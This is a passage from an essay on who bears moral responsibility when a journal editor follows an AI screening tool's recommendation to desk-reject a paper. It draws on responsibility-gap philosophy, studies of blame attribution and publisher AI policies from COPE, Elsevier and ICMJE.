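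Bias is harder to detect. Suppose twenty papers share the same minor flaw, ten from famous universities and ten from obscure ones. The tool comments on the flaw only in the papers from obscure universities. The editor checks each comment, finds it accurate and rejects all ten papers. Every rejected author receives a true criticism, but it does not explain why the editor rejected these papers and not the others.

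*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a similar danger in government as "value laundering", in which opaque software makes contestable value judgments look technical. For the highest-stakes decisions, it suggests requiring officials to give reasons instead of just approving or rejecting the AI's output. A journal with such a rule could stop its editors from adopting a bare score. But it would not discover the bias in the ten rejections unless somebody also compared them with the papers the tool let through.

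### Understanding, endorsing and defending a judgment

It may also be hard to say where the editor's own judgment begins. Zeiser mentions Crompton's 2021 work on the "decision-point dilemma". Crompton points out that decision support can make it hard to identify a purely human point of decision, and she questions whether it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases incline them to over-rely on AI. In the invented case, the editor saw the score before she read the abstract, so the tool may have influenced even her impression of the abstract.

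*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a similar problem in medicine. It distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence", which a tool has when its output materially shapes which options doctors consider or choose. A tool can have this influence even if its advice is officially optional, for example because doctors routinely defer to it.

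Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, bases ownership of a judgment on whether a person can understand, endorse and defend it, wherever it came from. An editor can therefore own a decision that software influenced, as nearly all decisions are at a journal that uses these tools. A reviewer may use a criticism that a model wrote if he has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from his own understanding of the paper. If he cannot evaluate the criticism, nobody owns it. Ye draws a similar contrast in journalism between using AI to brainstorm headlines and adopting an AI's framing of the facts without an editor verifying it.

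The editor who read only the score, the comment and the abstract fails this test because she cannot defend the rejection, even if she endorses it. Another editor might follow the tool's comment to page 6, confirm that the sample is too small and judge the flaw fatal. She would pass, even though the tool found the flaw and she does not know how the tool weighs one criterion against another.

Ye's test is more practical for journals than the demand for insight into the tool, because an editor can read a paper without the vendor's cooperation. But the test takes up the reading time that publishers hoped to save.

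Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgments that somebody must be able to explain, defend and correct. In peer review, these could include assessing novelty, identifying weaknesses and making the final recommendation. In newsrooms, they could include framing facts and interpreting sources. Ye does not ask for a complete record of prompts and revisions, because a record can show where a judgment came from but not whether anyone has taken responsibility for it. People may also avoid leaving records. Ye cites a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues because it could look like laziness.

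The proposal comes from a short workshop position paper and has not been tested in a trial. A journal that adopted it would need some way to check whether editors understood a judgment, because they could easily say they did. Asking them random questions about past rejections would be a reasonable start, provided they had to answer without looking at the tool's comments.

### Referees are opaque too

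Editors have always relied on referees whose values they cannot inspect. A referee may dislike a method or want to protect his own results, but the editor sees only his report. If she does not own a decision because she could not examine the values behind the advice, then perhaps she has never fully owned a decision that relied on referees. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a gap between the grounds for a decision and what the person who authorises it can understand and challenge, and notes that the problem is not unique to AI.

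Zeiser accepts that people often have to rely on scientific studies and other people's testimony, which may also depend on value judgments. He thinks AI may be worse because its designers make many such judgments by intuition, without a formal method. But referees also rely heavily on intuition, so AI differs little from refereeing in this respect.

A referee, unlike a language model, can answer for his advice. The editor can ask him what he meant and, if he was careless, hold it against him. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) makes a similar point about human decision-makers, whose reasoning people can challenge. A language model can answer follow-up questions, but it cannot take responsibility for its answers.

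Referees also give more signs of error than AI tools do. Buijsman and colleagues point out that radiologists learn to recognise when a scan is failing, whereas AI systems seldom give such warnings. An editor may notice that a referee's report is two lines long or describes the wrong experiment, but a score of 3 looks the same whether the software processed the whole paper or lost half of it.

Referees also have different prejudices, so an editor who uses different referees for different papers exposes her authors to a range of tastes. A single tool may apply the same bias to all 1,000 submissions.

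These are reasons to be more careful with a tool than with a referee, but they do not excuse careless use of referees. An editor who rejects a paper because of two negative reports she has not read also fails Ye's test. She needs an argument she can check against the paper, whether it comes from a tool or a referee.

### Owning the choice to defer

Someone might defend the editor by saying that the choice to trust the tool is at least her own, and that she is answerable for it in Smith's sense. That choice reflects her view of how to balance authors' losses against her time.

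This seems right, but only about the editor's decision to reject a flagged paper without reading it. The judgment that the paper is insignificant isn't hers, because she never made it. If she pastes the tool's comment about significance into her letter, she misleads the author about what she thinks.

Babushkina argues that a person who uses an AI's output in a decision is obliged to evaluate whether it is a good reason for acting. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal as a family pet without seeing it. A classifier with an impressive success rate identifies the animal as probably a dog. But the classifier recognises wolves by the snow in their pictures, so it could mistake a wolf photographed without snow for a dog. Being ready to take the blame if the animal turns out to be a wolf does not prevent the family from adopting one. In the same way, a publisher's statement that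 its editors remain responsible does not by itself protect authors.

An editor who has found out what the score predicts and how often the tool is wrong can defend her policy much better. She could tell the author that the journal accepts losing 30 sound papers in every 1,000 submissions to avoid 630 wasted reviews, which would at least give him a reason he could dispute.

Sometimes an editor has no choice about deferring to the tool. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* considers a nurse who correctly follows flawed guidelines. He has done nothing wrong, and responsibility goes back to the people who wrote the guidelines. An editor ordered to reject every flagged paper would have a similar defence, but an editor who is free to ignore the flag would not, because she has to decide whether to follow it.

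### Decisions that a person should make

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka argues that some roles oblige people to make high-stakes decisions themselves, even if an AI would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. Her main examples are judges, doctors and citizens. A defendant who faces life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the sentence means for his life, endorses it and bears its moral weight. A judge who merely reports an AI's conclusion denies him the respect he is owed as a human being. Susienka doubts that a power to override the AI would solve the problem, because people under pressure to conform would seldom use it.

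She also thinks that outsourcing harms the people who do it. A judge who applies a law to a particular person keeps asking whether the law is a good one. This part of the argument applies well to editors. An editor is more likely to begin doubting her journal's policy on replications if she reads the replication studies she rejects than if she reads only their scores.

The argument about respect is harder to apply. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions, and an author can usually submit a desk-rejected paper elsewhere. It would also apply to editors who reject papers in sixty seconds without any software. She overstates her case when she argues that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. If only one in 22 flagged papers merits review, a flag is evidence about each of them, though not enough to show what is wrong with any particular one.

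Some editorial decisions do have higher stakes. When a journal rejects a paper for plagiarism, or because it appears to come from a paper mill, it accuses the paper's author of dishonesty. An editor who relies only on a match percentage makes that accusation without judging whether it is true. In such cases, Susienka's argument gives the editor a good reason to examine the evidence herself, however accurate the software is.

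## Whether responsibility goes missing among editor, publisher and vendor

The editor in the invented case does not own the judgment that the paper was weak. If nobody else owns it either, the author may have suffered a wrong for which nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which someone ought to be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. They disagree about whether such gaps exist, and some who think they do doubt that they matter.

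### Machines that nobody controls

The idea that responsibility can go missing comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Both rules assume that people are responsible only if they had control, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.

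Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour depends on their experience as well as their programming. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building ordered it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. He also thinks society needs such machines too much to avoid the problem by giving them up.

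Matthias's argument assumes that nobody controls the outcome, and that assumption no longer holds when a person adopts a machine's advice. The invented tool cannot reject a paper. Its score may be as hard to predict as the lift's movements, but the editor sees the score before anything happens, and she can open the paper and refuse the advice. The argument would apply much more directly if the journal let the tool reject papers by itself.

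Matthias anticipated this reply. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and in a footnote he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it because the program is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert in control of it, nobody would need the machine.

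A journal does have experts, but it buys the tool because they are short of time, and Matthias also says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. Checking all 660 flags would take 220 hours at 20 minutes a paper. It would take 11 hours at one minute a paper, the pace Hum's chief executive has in mind for obvious rejections. An editor with 11 hours can refuse any particular flag, but she cannot spend 20 minutes on each. Her control is therefore real but limited by a budget that somebody at the publisher set.

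### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several problems. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, and finds the causes in organisations, law and commerce as well as in learning software.

A culpability gap arises when people contribute to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. Suppose another company updates the language model that the vendor's tool runs on, and the tool starts giving interview-based studies lower scores. The vendor tested the update on other journals' papers and found no problems. The publisher had tested the earlier version, and the editor had months of good experience with the tool. The journal rejects sound papers, even though all three took reasonable precautions.

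A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot answer ordinary questions about why they did something. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "accountability" to mean the duty to explain oneself, which is closer to answerability. Their example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The invented editor is in the same position when she can only repeat what the tool recommended. Opaque software can cause this gap, and so can secrecy. A vendor may understand its scoring formula but withhold it from customers to protect it from competitors. Better techniques for explaining software would not help the author in that case.

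Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum. Software can move discretion from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that voters cannot question. Most journals are not public bodies, so a public broadcaster is a better example. If a parliamentary committee asked why an election story appeared so low on the broadcaster's home page, and the editors knew only that a supplier's ranking had put it there, they could not give the explanation the committee was entitled to.

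An active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. Some people do not realise they have this duty. A product manager at a publisher may believe that faster decisions serve authors and that looking for bias is somebody else's job. Others know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like an editor who knows she should read more of each paper but does not because the queue would grow.

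In the invented case, it is much clearer that the journal failed to explain its decision than that no one is to blame. The editor could have opened the paper, and the publisher could have counted the tool's errors, so neither has an obvious excuse. The journal can still repair its failure to explain by having an editor read the paper now and tell the author that the rejection was a mistake.

### Many hands

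Large organisations produced culpability gaps long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. The rejected author faces a similar difficulty. The editor rejected the paper, but a manager bought the tool, an engineer chose the threshold, and the software may have learned from earlier editors' decisions.

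Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. An editor who tells an author "the tool recommended it" is blaming the computer.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson holds a person responsible for an outcome if her act or omission was one of its causes and she did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The editor could truthfully say that any of her colleagues would have followed the flag, but each colleague could say the same, and accepting the excuse would leave nobody responsible for a rejection that any of them could have prevented.

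Thompson also says that failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Matthias, by contrast, says that knowing how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against an error, and so does not help to settle who is responsible for one. Thompson's view seems right about the publisher. Nobody there could have known that the tool would misjudge this author's paper, but a proper test would have shown how many sound papers the journal loses by following every flag. The publisher's managers have to answer for accepting that loss or for never measuring it. The vendor shares the blame if it advertised the accuracy of the flags but did not disclose that some flagged papers were sound.

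Hospitals have the same difficulty. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who plan a cancer patient's treatment. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) discuss a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, a neural network that learns from doctors' past decisions and scores the treatment options for a new patient. If its advice harms someone, the doctor, the hospital, the developers and the vendor could all be responsible. Bleher and Braun call this diffusion. In their view, a responsibility gap is avoidable but can arise when nobody manages the diffusion, much as bystanders at an emergency each wait for someone else to help.

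In German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for her department, management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can still sue the doctor who treated him. A journal could similarly make the editor responsible for how she read the paper and the publisher responsible for the tool and her working hours, so the author would know where to take each complaint.

A 2025 newspaper case shows what can happen when nobody has settled who is responsible. On 18 May, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to produce the list and hadn't checked it. The paper got the supplement from King Features, a Hearst syndicate, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too. Nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom had reviewed it, because the paper assumed the syndicate had.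 King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, saying he had broken its rules on AI.

This case concerned generated text, and no editor at the Sun-Times adopted a recommendation. But it involved as many parties as the hypothetical case, and each was still responsible. Buscaglia could have found the errors in minutes, and he accepted that he had no excuse. The syndicate sold pages full of invented books, and the paper printed them under its own name without reading them. Buscaglia's carelessness does not reduce that of either company. Nobody had the job of looking up the titles before publication.

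### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI makes too many people responsible, not too few. He is concerned with answerability, and he thinks a person must answer for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every reasonable care but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver cannot tell the child's parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was careful.

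Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that same reason still gives us reason to do the next best thing. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people. Now that he has hit someone, the next best thing includes answering to the family.

On this view, two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because the involvement of one does not excuse the other. Someone who contributed only a little may have a less stringent duty to answer, but still has one. In the invented case, the editor, the manager who bought the tool and the engineer who chose the threshold would all have to answer to the author, even if all of them had been careful.

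Nobody can hold everyone involved answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can help by taking responsibility, since someone who volunteers to answer gives others permission to hold her to it. A publisher would be doing something similar if it invited authors to bring complaints about its tools directly to it.

Kiener may assign obligations to too many people. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks. That is plausible for the vendor, which sells software for screening manuscripts, but less so for engineers at another company who trained a general-purpose model and may never have heard of desk rejection.

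The answers Kiener requires can also contain very little information. A faultless driver can discharge his duty by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Many people may owe the rejected author an answer, as Kiener says, but all of them could tell him the same thing without anyone being able to explain why the journal turned down his paper.

His theory matters most for people who took proper care. Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable at all, because the accident reflects no judgment of his. But the editor chose to rely on the score, and so is answerable on either view. The two philosophers would disagree about whether a vendor's engineer is answerable for a flaw missed despite thorough testing.

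Critics could object that answering is not the same as deserving blame, so a gap in blame might remain. Kiener replies that if people answer properly, it is unclear why anyone would need to blame them as well, unless the inquiry reveals a fault. A journal could sensibly ask everyone what they did before deciding whether anyone did wrong.

### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers think the worry about gaps is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard, whose view Bleher and Braun summarise, points out that people already assign responsibility in cases that aren't clear-cut. For example, we hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control and could not have foreseen it. The comparison works less well for blame than for repairing harm, since we can expect the owner of a normally gentle dog to pay for a torn coat without thinking any worse of him.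 Similarly, the publisher could owe the author a fresh review whether or not anyone is to blame.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their view, a harm that a machine causes may be blameless, or the blame may fall indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Which applies depends on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In the invented case, this shifts the focus from the one rejection to the tool's error rate. If losing 30 sound papers in 1,000 submissions is an acceptable risk, the author has been unlucky. If it isn't, the vendor is to blame for selling a tool that risky, or the publisher for using it that way.

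Simpson and Müller defended a similar position in 2016 by comparing AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable if its builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming its conclusion, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while people still disagree about what reasonable care with AI would be. Manuscript screening has no agreed standard either, so nobody can say whether a tool that flags one sound paper in ten is acceptable.

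Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may occur but asks why they should trouble us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that nobody can coherently acknowledge a gap and be indifferent to it. Champagne has a point about the word, because calling something a gap implies that something that ought to be there is missing. But this does not settle whether somebody ought to be to blame for every wrongful rejection, and for some rejections probably nobody ought to be.

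Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can have some value. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors. If the government chooses officials, some of them will wrongly deny people money they are owed. Munch and colleagues think being responsible for a wrong is bad for the person who did it, even if she faces no punishment or guilt. If your daughter had been in a fight and nobody would ever find out who started it, you would still hope that she hadn't. The government therefore has one reason to prefer the AI system, though Munch and colleagues accept that other reasons may well outweigh it.

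Their argument applies only to a system that decides by itself. A publisher that wanted to spare its editors from doing wrong would have to automate rejections completely, leaving authors with no human decision-maker to question. If the publisher instead keeps an editor to approve flags she has no time to check, authors get little more protection than under full automation, and the editor may still be responsible for the mistakes.

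### The nearest person

Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged and the crew had to fly the plane themselves. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, in which pilots mostly monitor automated systems. They mishandled a recoverable stall. The aircraft's design made recovery harder, because the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it.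 American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the pilot and the software fail together, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned. Calling a screening tool "advisory" can have the same effect. If the tool only makes recommendations, its vendor can claim that it worked as intended however bad the recommendation was, and every wrongful rejection becomes an editor's error.

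Operators do not always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and months of inquiry had established that the manufacturer was at fault by the time the press reported the accidents. A journal would make such an inquiry possible by keeping a record of scores, thresholds and software versions.

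Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her examples show how operators can come to be blamed but not how often this happens. Desk rejections, unlike those accidents, seldom make the news. But a rejected author complains to the person who signed the rejection letter, which may not name the vendor.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, explain why it is wrong to blame only the person nearest the harm. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The editor's decision to accept the recommendation meets this test, but so do the vendor's threshold and the publisher's decision to buy the tool. Neither being a cause nor having a duty attached to one's job is enough to make someone blameworthy. Blaming the human in the loop just because she was closest to the harm makes her a scapegoat.

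The editor's position differs somewhat from that of the pilots, who had about four minutes in a cockpit full of alarms, because she could have opened any paper she liked. Whether she is a crumple zone or was careless depends on how much she could have done in the time she had.

### What the editor had time to do

Suppose the publisher gives the editor 53 hours to deal with the 660 flagged papers. She spends just under five minutes on each and follows every flag, so the journal loses all 30 sound papers among them.

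She could have used the same hours better. If she had spent 20 minutes on each of the 132 papers that scored closest to the threshold and one minute on each of the others, she would have saved 12 sound papers. This assumes, as before, that those 132 papers contain half of the wrong flags and that a careful check finds 80 percent of errors. Checking every flag carefully would have saved 24 sound papers and still missed six, but it would have taken 220 hours.

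| Sound papers lost | What would have saved them | Who could have arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Careful checks of the flags closest to the threshold | The editor, in the time she had |
| 12 | Careful checks of all the other flags | The publisher, by paying for 167 more hours |
| 6 | A more accurate tool, or outside review | The vendor or the publisher |

The editor is to blame for the 12 in the top row only if she knew, or should have known, where the tool makes most of its mistakes. She could not have found that out on her own. If neither the publisher nor the vendor had tested for it, the best she could have done was to check 132 flags at random, which would have saved about five papers. The publisher would then be responsible for failing to save the other seven, or the vendor would be if it had the figures and did not share them.

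The publisher is not automatically to blame for the 12 in the middle row, because saving each one would have taken about 14 hours of an expert's time, which it might reasonably decide is too much. If it decided this openly and told authors, those losses might be blameless in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's sense, though the publisher would still owe authors an explanation. But if it never asked what authors would lose under the 53-hour limit, or if it promised them that an expert would assess every paper, it is more to blame for these losses than the editor.

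The vendor is to blame for the other six if it skipped ordinary tests or hid a known weakness. If it did neither, and the publisher had good reason not to send every flagged paper out for review, perhaps nobody is to blame for them. This is the most plausible case of Matthias's gap at the journal, but calling it a gap assumes that somebody ought to be to blame.

"I had no choice" is rarely a complete excuse. Thompson recalls Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, but we have to judge him by the options he had. The editor could have checked selectively, asked for help or let the queue grow. If she had warned the publisher that she could not check the flags properly, and the publisher had told her to keep to the deadline, most of the blame would pass to the publisher.

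Automation bias also gives her at best a partial excuse for trusting the tool. Most of Skitka's students disregarded at least one wrong instruction, so people can resist the bias. But it is common, and Thompson expects officials to anticipate common patterns of fault and take precautions against them. A publisher that gives editors a tool, little time and no training has good reason to expect over-reliance. The editor's bias therefore counts more against the publisher than in her favour.

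Whom the author should hold responsible depends largely on his paper's score. If it was just below the threshold and the editor knew that such flags were unreliable, his complaint is mainly against her. If it was far below, she had good reason to spend her time on other papers, and he should ask the publisher why nobody had time to read his.

### Whom observers blame

Observers assign blame somewhat differently. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about an AI triage system that misclassified a hospital patient, with fatal results. The participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board.

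In some versions of the story, the nurse had to approve the system's decisions, while in others she stepped in only when necessary. This distinction, which regulators and academics emphasize, hardly affected the ratings. Ratings of the nurse differed greatly only in a version where the system ran without human control. If a journal requires an editor to approve every rejection, outsiders might therefore judge her much as they would if she only had the power to intervene.

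The second experiment also varied whether the system met a standard of meaningful human control. To meet it, a system must respond to relevant human reasons, and its results must be traceable to a person who understands it. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system failed this standard, although the effects were fairly small. Their ratings of the nurse did not change significantly.

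That result could mean that the participants treated the nurse as a crumple zone, blaming her as much as ever for a system that others had designed badly. But it also fits Kiener's view that responsibility is not a pie, since a board's carelessness does not reduce a nurse's. Evidence that the bad design reduced what she could know or do would justify blaming her less.

In another experiment, the human's share of the work made a large difference. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In one, the AI only organised documents. In another, it recommended a decision that the human reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for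 procedural errors.

| Role of the AI | Responsibility of the human (1 to 7) | Responsibility of the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The three accounts also differed in how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene, so Liu and Li cannot say which difference mattered. The participants were all between 18 and 35 and lived in one city. The responsibility ratings combined blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, though someone can have one of these without the others.

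Neither experiment shows who deserves blame. Participants in Liu and Li's study held the AI more responsible than the human when it had done most of the analysis. But software cannot apologise to an author or pay for a second review, and Porter and colleagues take the standard view that it cannot be morally responsible. The lower ratings for the human may be fair if she had little power to intervene, but would be unfair to the author if the human could have intervened and neglected to. A publisher could exploit the pattern by giving its tool more of the work, so that outsiders blamed its editors less while each paper got less human attention.

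## How publishing rules divide responsibility between publisher and editor

Publishing rules differ on who is accountable when an editor adopts an AI tool's recommendation. COPE holds the journal and its publisher accountable for editorial decisions, including those based on an AI recommendation. The publisher Elsevier, in *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), tells editors that they "remain fully responsible and accountable". The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) covers AI in its January 2026 recommendations for medical journals, under the heading *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, but does not specify who is accountable in this situation.

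The three also differ on what a tool may do, what authors should learn about it, and what happens afterwards.

| | COPE | Elsevier | ICMJE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable | Journal and publisher | Editor | Humans, for the accuracy of AI-assisted content |
| Whether a tool may inform a decision | Yes, but it may not accept or reject a paper alone | Yes, for tasks such as matching a paper to a journal's scope | Not ruled out, if the manuscript stays confidential or the author agrees |
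| What the journal should disclose | Which steps are automated and where AI makes decisions | A general list of uses | Which tool it used and for what purpose |
| What the editor must check | Enough to make an informed choice | The paper, by her own evaluation | AI-written extras such as patient summaries |
| How an author can appeal | As for any other decision | Not covered in the AI policy | Not covered in the section on AI |

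None of these rules gives the author a claim against the vendor. COPE encourages AI vendors to be transparent and accountable, but the purpose is to help journals use the tools responsibly.

### Publisher or editor

COPE's position comes from its 2021 discussion document, which is not formal policy. Marie Soulière, who wrote it on behalf of COPE's council, also helped develop Frontiers' screening assistant, so the document reflects some experience of how publishers use these tools.

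COPE's 2021 document is still its clearest answer on whether the publisher or the editor is accountable. In July 2026 COPE introduced a Code of Conduct and a set of Core Principles, but these replaced an older framework that it had retired in 2024. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that COPE deliberately gave AI no provision of its own in the Code, because the tools change so quickly that specific references might have been out of date on publication. COPE instead expects members to deal with AI through general principles such as transparency, integrity and accountability. That is a sensible way to keep a code current, but a general principle of accountability does not settle which of the two is accountable.

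COPE and Elsevier do not strictly contradict each other, because the publisher and the editor could both be fully answerable for one rejection, as Kiener would say. COPE also distinguishes making a decision from being accountable for it. Under its retraction guidance, for example, the editor decides whether to retract an article and need not wait for a university to finish its investigation.

Holding editors responsible for their decisions also helps protect their independence. A publisher that had to answer for every decision would want a say in each one, and authors benefit when editors can reject a paper without asking a company that earns money from publishing. But this only justifies holding editors responsible for what they control. In the invented case, the editor did not choose the tool, its threshold or how many hours she had, and the publisher could answer for those without threatening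 her independence.

ICMJE's guidance does not specify whether the publisher or the editor is responsible when an editor adopts an AI tool's recommendation. It makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of content generated with the help of AI, and it addresses its principles to "editors/publishers" as if they were one party. The part on editors, *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, covers asking authors about their use of AI, keeping manuscripts confidential, and disclosing AI used in copy-editing and production. It also makes editors responsible for the accuracy of podcasts, educational questions and patient summaries that a journal produces with AI. An editor can check a patient summary against the article, but a recommendation to reject a paper is a judgment that is never published. Even on a broad reading of "content" that includes the tool's comment on a manuscript,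 the editor would be responsible for whether the comment is true, not for whether it was a good enough reason to reject the paper.

### How far a tool may inform the decision

COPE recommends that any final decision on a paper "should directly involve an editor". Before that decision, it accepts automation for speed, validation and even quality assessment. The invented editor meets this standard if involvement means reading the score and issuing the rejection. On that reading, she would meet it even if her publisher had ordered her to reject every flagged paper, since a person would still be issuing each decision. But COPE adds that AI should help people to make "informed choices", which suggests that the editor should do more than click a button. The author and the editor would disagree about whether a score, a comment and an abstract are enough for an informed choice.

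Elsevier's earlier guidance for book editors, *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the editing process*, told them not to use AI to help evaluate manuscripts, on the grounds that the critical thinking required was beyond the technology. A journal hosted by George Fox University adapted Elsevier's rules in its *Statement on the Use of AI*, which also bars editors from using AI in evaluation or decisions and calls this work "a job for humans". Elsevier's current journal policy, updated in June 2026, no longer contains the ban. Editors now have access to AI tools within Elsevier's systems that suggest reviewers, match submissions to a journal's scope and detect duplicates. They may not upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool outside those systems. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains the update to authors but does not mention the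 ban's removal.

Under the earlier rule, the editor in the invented case was at fault as soon as she let the score influence her, and a publisher that supplied the score would have been helping her to break its own policy. Under the current rule, she is at fault only if the tool replaced her "critical thinking, independent evaluation or final decision-making". It probably did, since she had little else to base her decision on. The list of permitted tools does not include one that scores merit, but the list gives examples and may not be complete.

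A journal that copied an earlier version of Elsevier's policy will not have its rule updated automatically when Elsevier changes the policy. Two journals could therefore cite the same publisher's policy and treat the same editor differently.

In Panda (2025), *Rethinking peer review in the AI era with responsibility and transparency*, Elsevier's director of generative AI, Alina Helsloot, calls AI "a support tool, not a decision-maker". This common distinction does not separate careful adoption from careless adoption, because the tool is a support tool in both cases, as it was at the invented journal.

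Frontiers released guidance in April 2026 that goes beyond allowing or forbidding AI, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle* describes "permission-to-proceed" checkpoints. At these, the user considers the impact of the task, who oversees it, how AI use is governed, what she may enter into the tool, and how she will verify the output. If she can't satisfy these conditions, Frontiers recommends using AI only for low-impact tasks or not at all.

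The hypothetical editor would have trouble with verification, because she had no plan for checking whether the paper was as weak as its score implied. Her journal could still have let her use the tool to decide which papers to read first. Ordering papers has much less impact than rejecting them, provided she eventually reads the lowest-ranked ones.

### What authors learn about the tool

According to COPE, authors have a right to know which processes a journal has automated and "where AI decisions were involved". A recommendation that an editor adopts fits neither description well. Because the editor made the decision, a publisher that wanted to keep quiet about its tool could argue that there was no AI decision to disclose. COPE probably did not intend this, because its advice on appeals expressly includes decisions based on an AI recommendation. But authors cannot make much use of that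 advice if they do not know about the recommendation.

ICMJE's broader principle is that editors and publishers should be transparent about using AI at any stage of the editorial process and disclose which tool they used and why. That would cover the screening tool, though ICMJE does not specify whether the author should learn about the tool from the journal's website or from his rejection letter.

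The decision letter is far more useful to an author who wants to challenge a decision. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, offers its editors a model statement to include in these letters. Editors state that they used AI to edit the letter's language, that "no AI tool has been used for editorial evaluation", and that they have not uploaded any of the submission to an AI tool. The invented editor could not truthfully sign this statement. If her journal required either the statement or a description of what the tool had recommended, she would at least have to notice how much she had relied on it.

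Elsevier publicly lists its uses of AI but warns that they vary by journal. Its policy's section for editors does not require them to disclose anything to authors, even when an editor rejects a paper partly because an AI tool found it out of scope. The same policy is much stricter with authors, who must name the tool, give its purpose and describe their oversight if they use AI to reorganise part of a paper.

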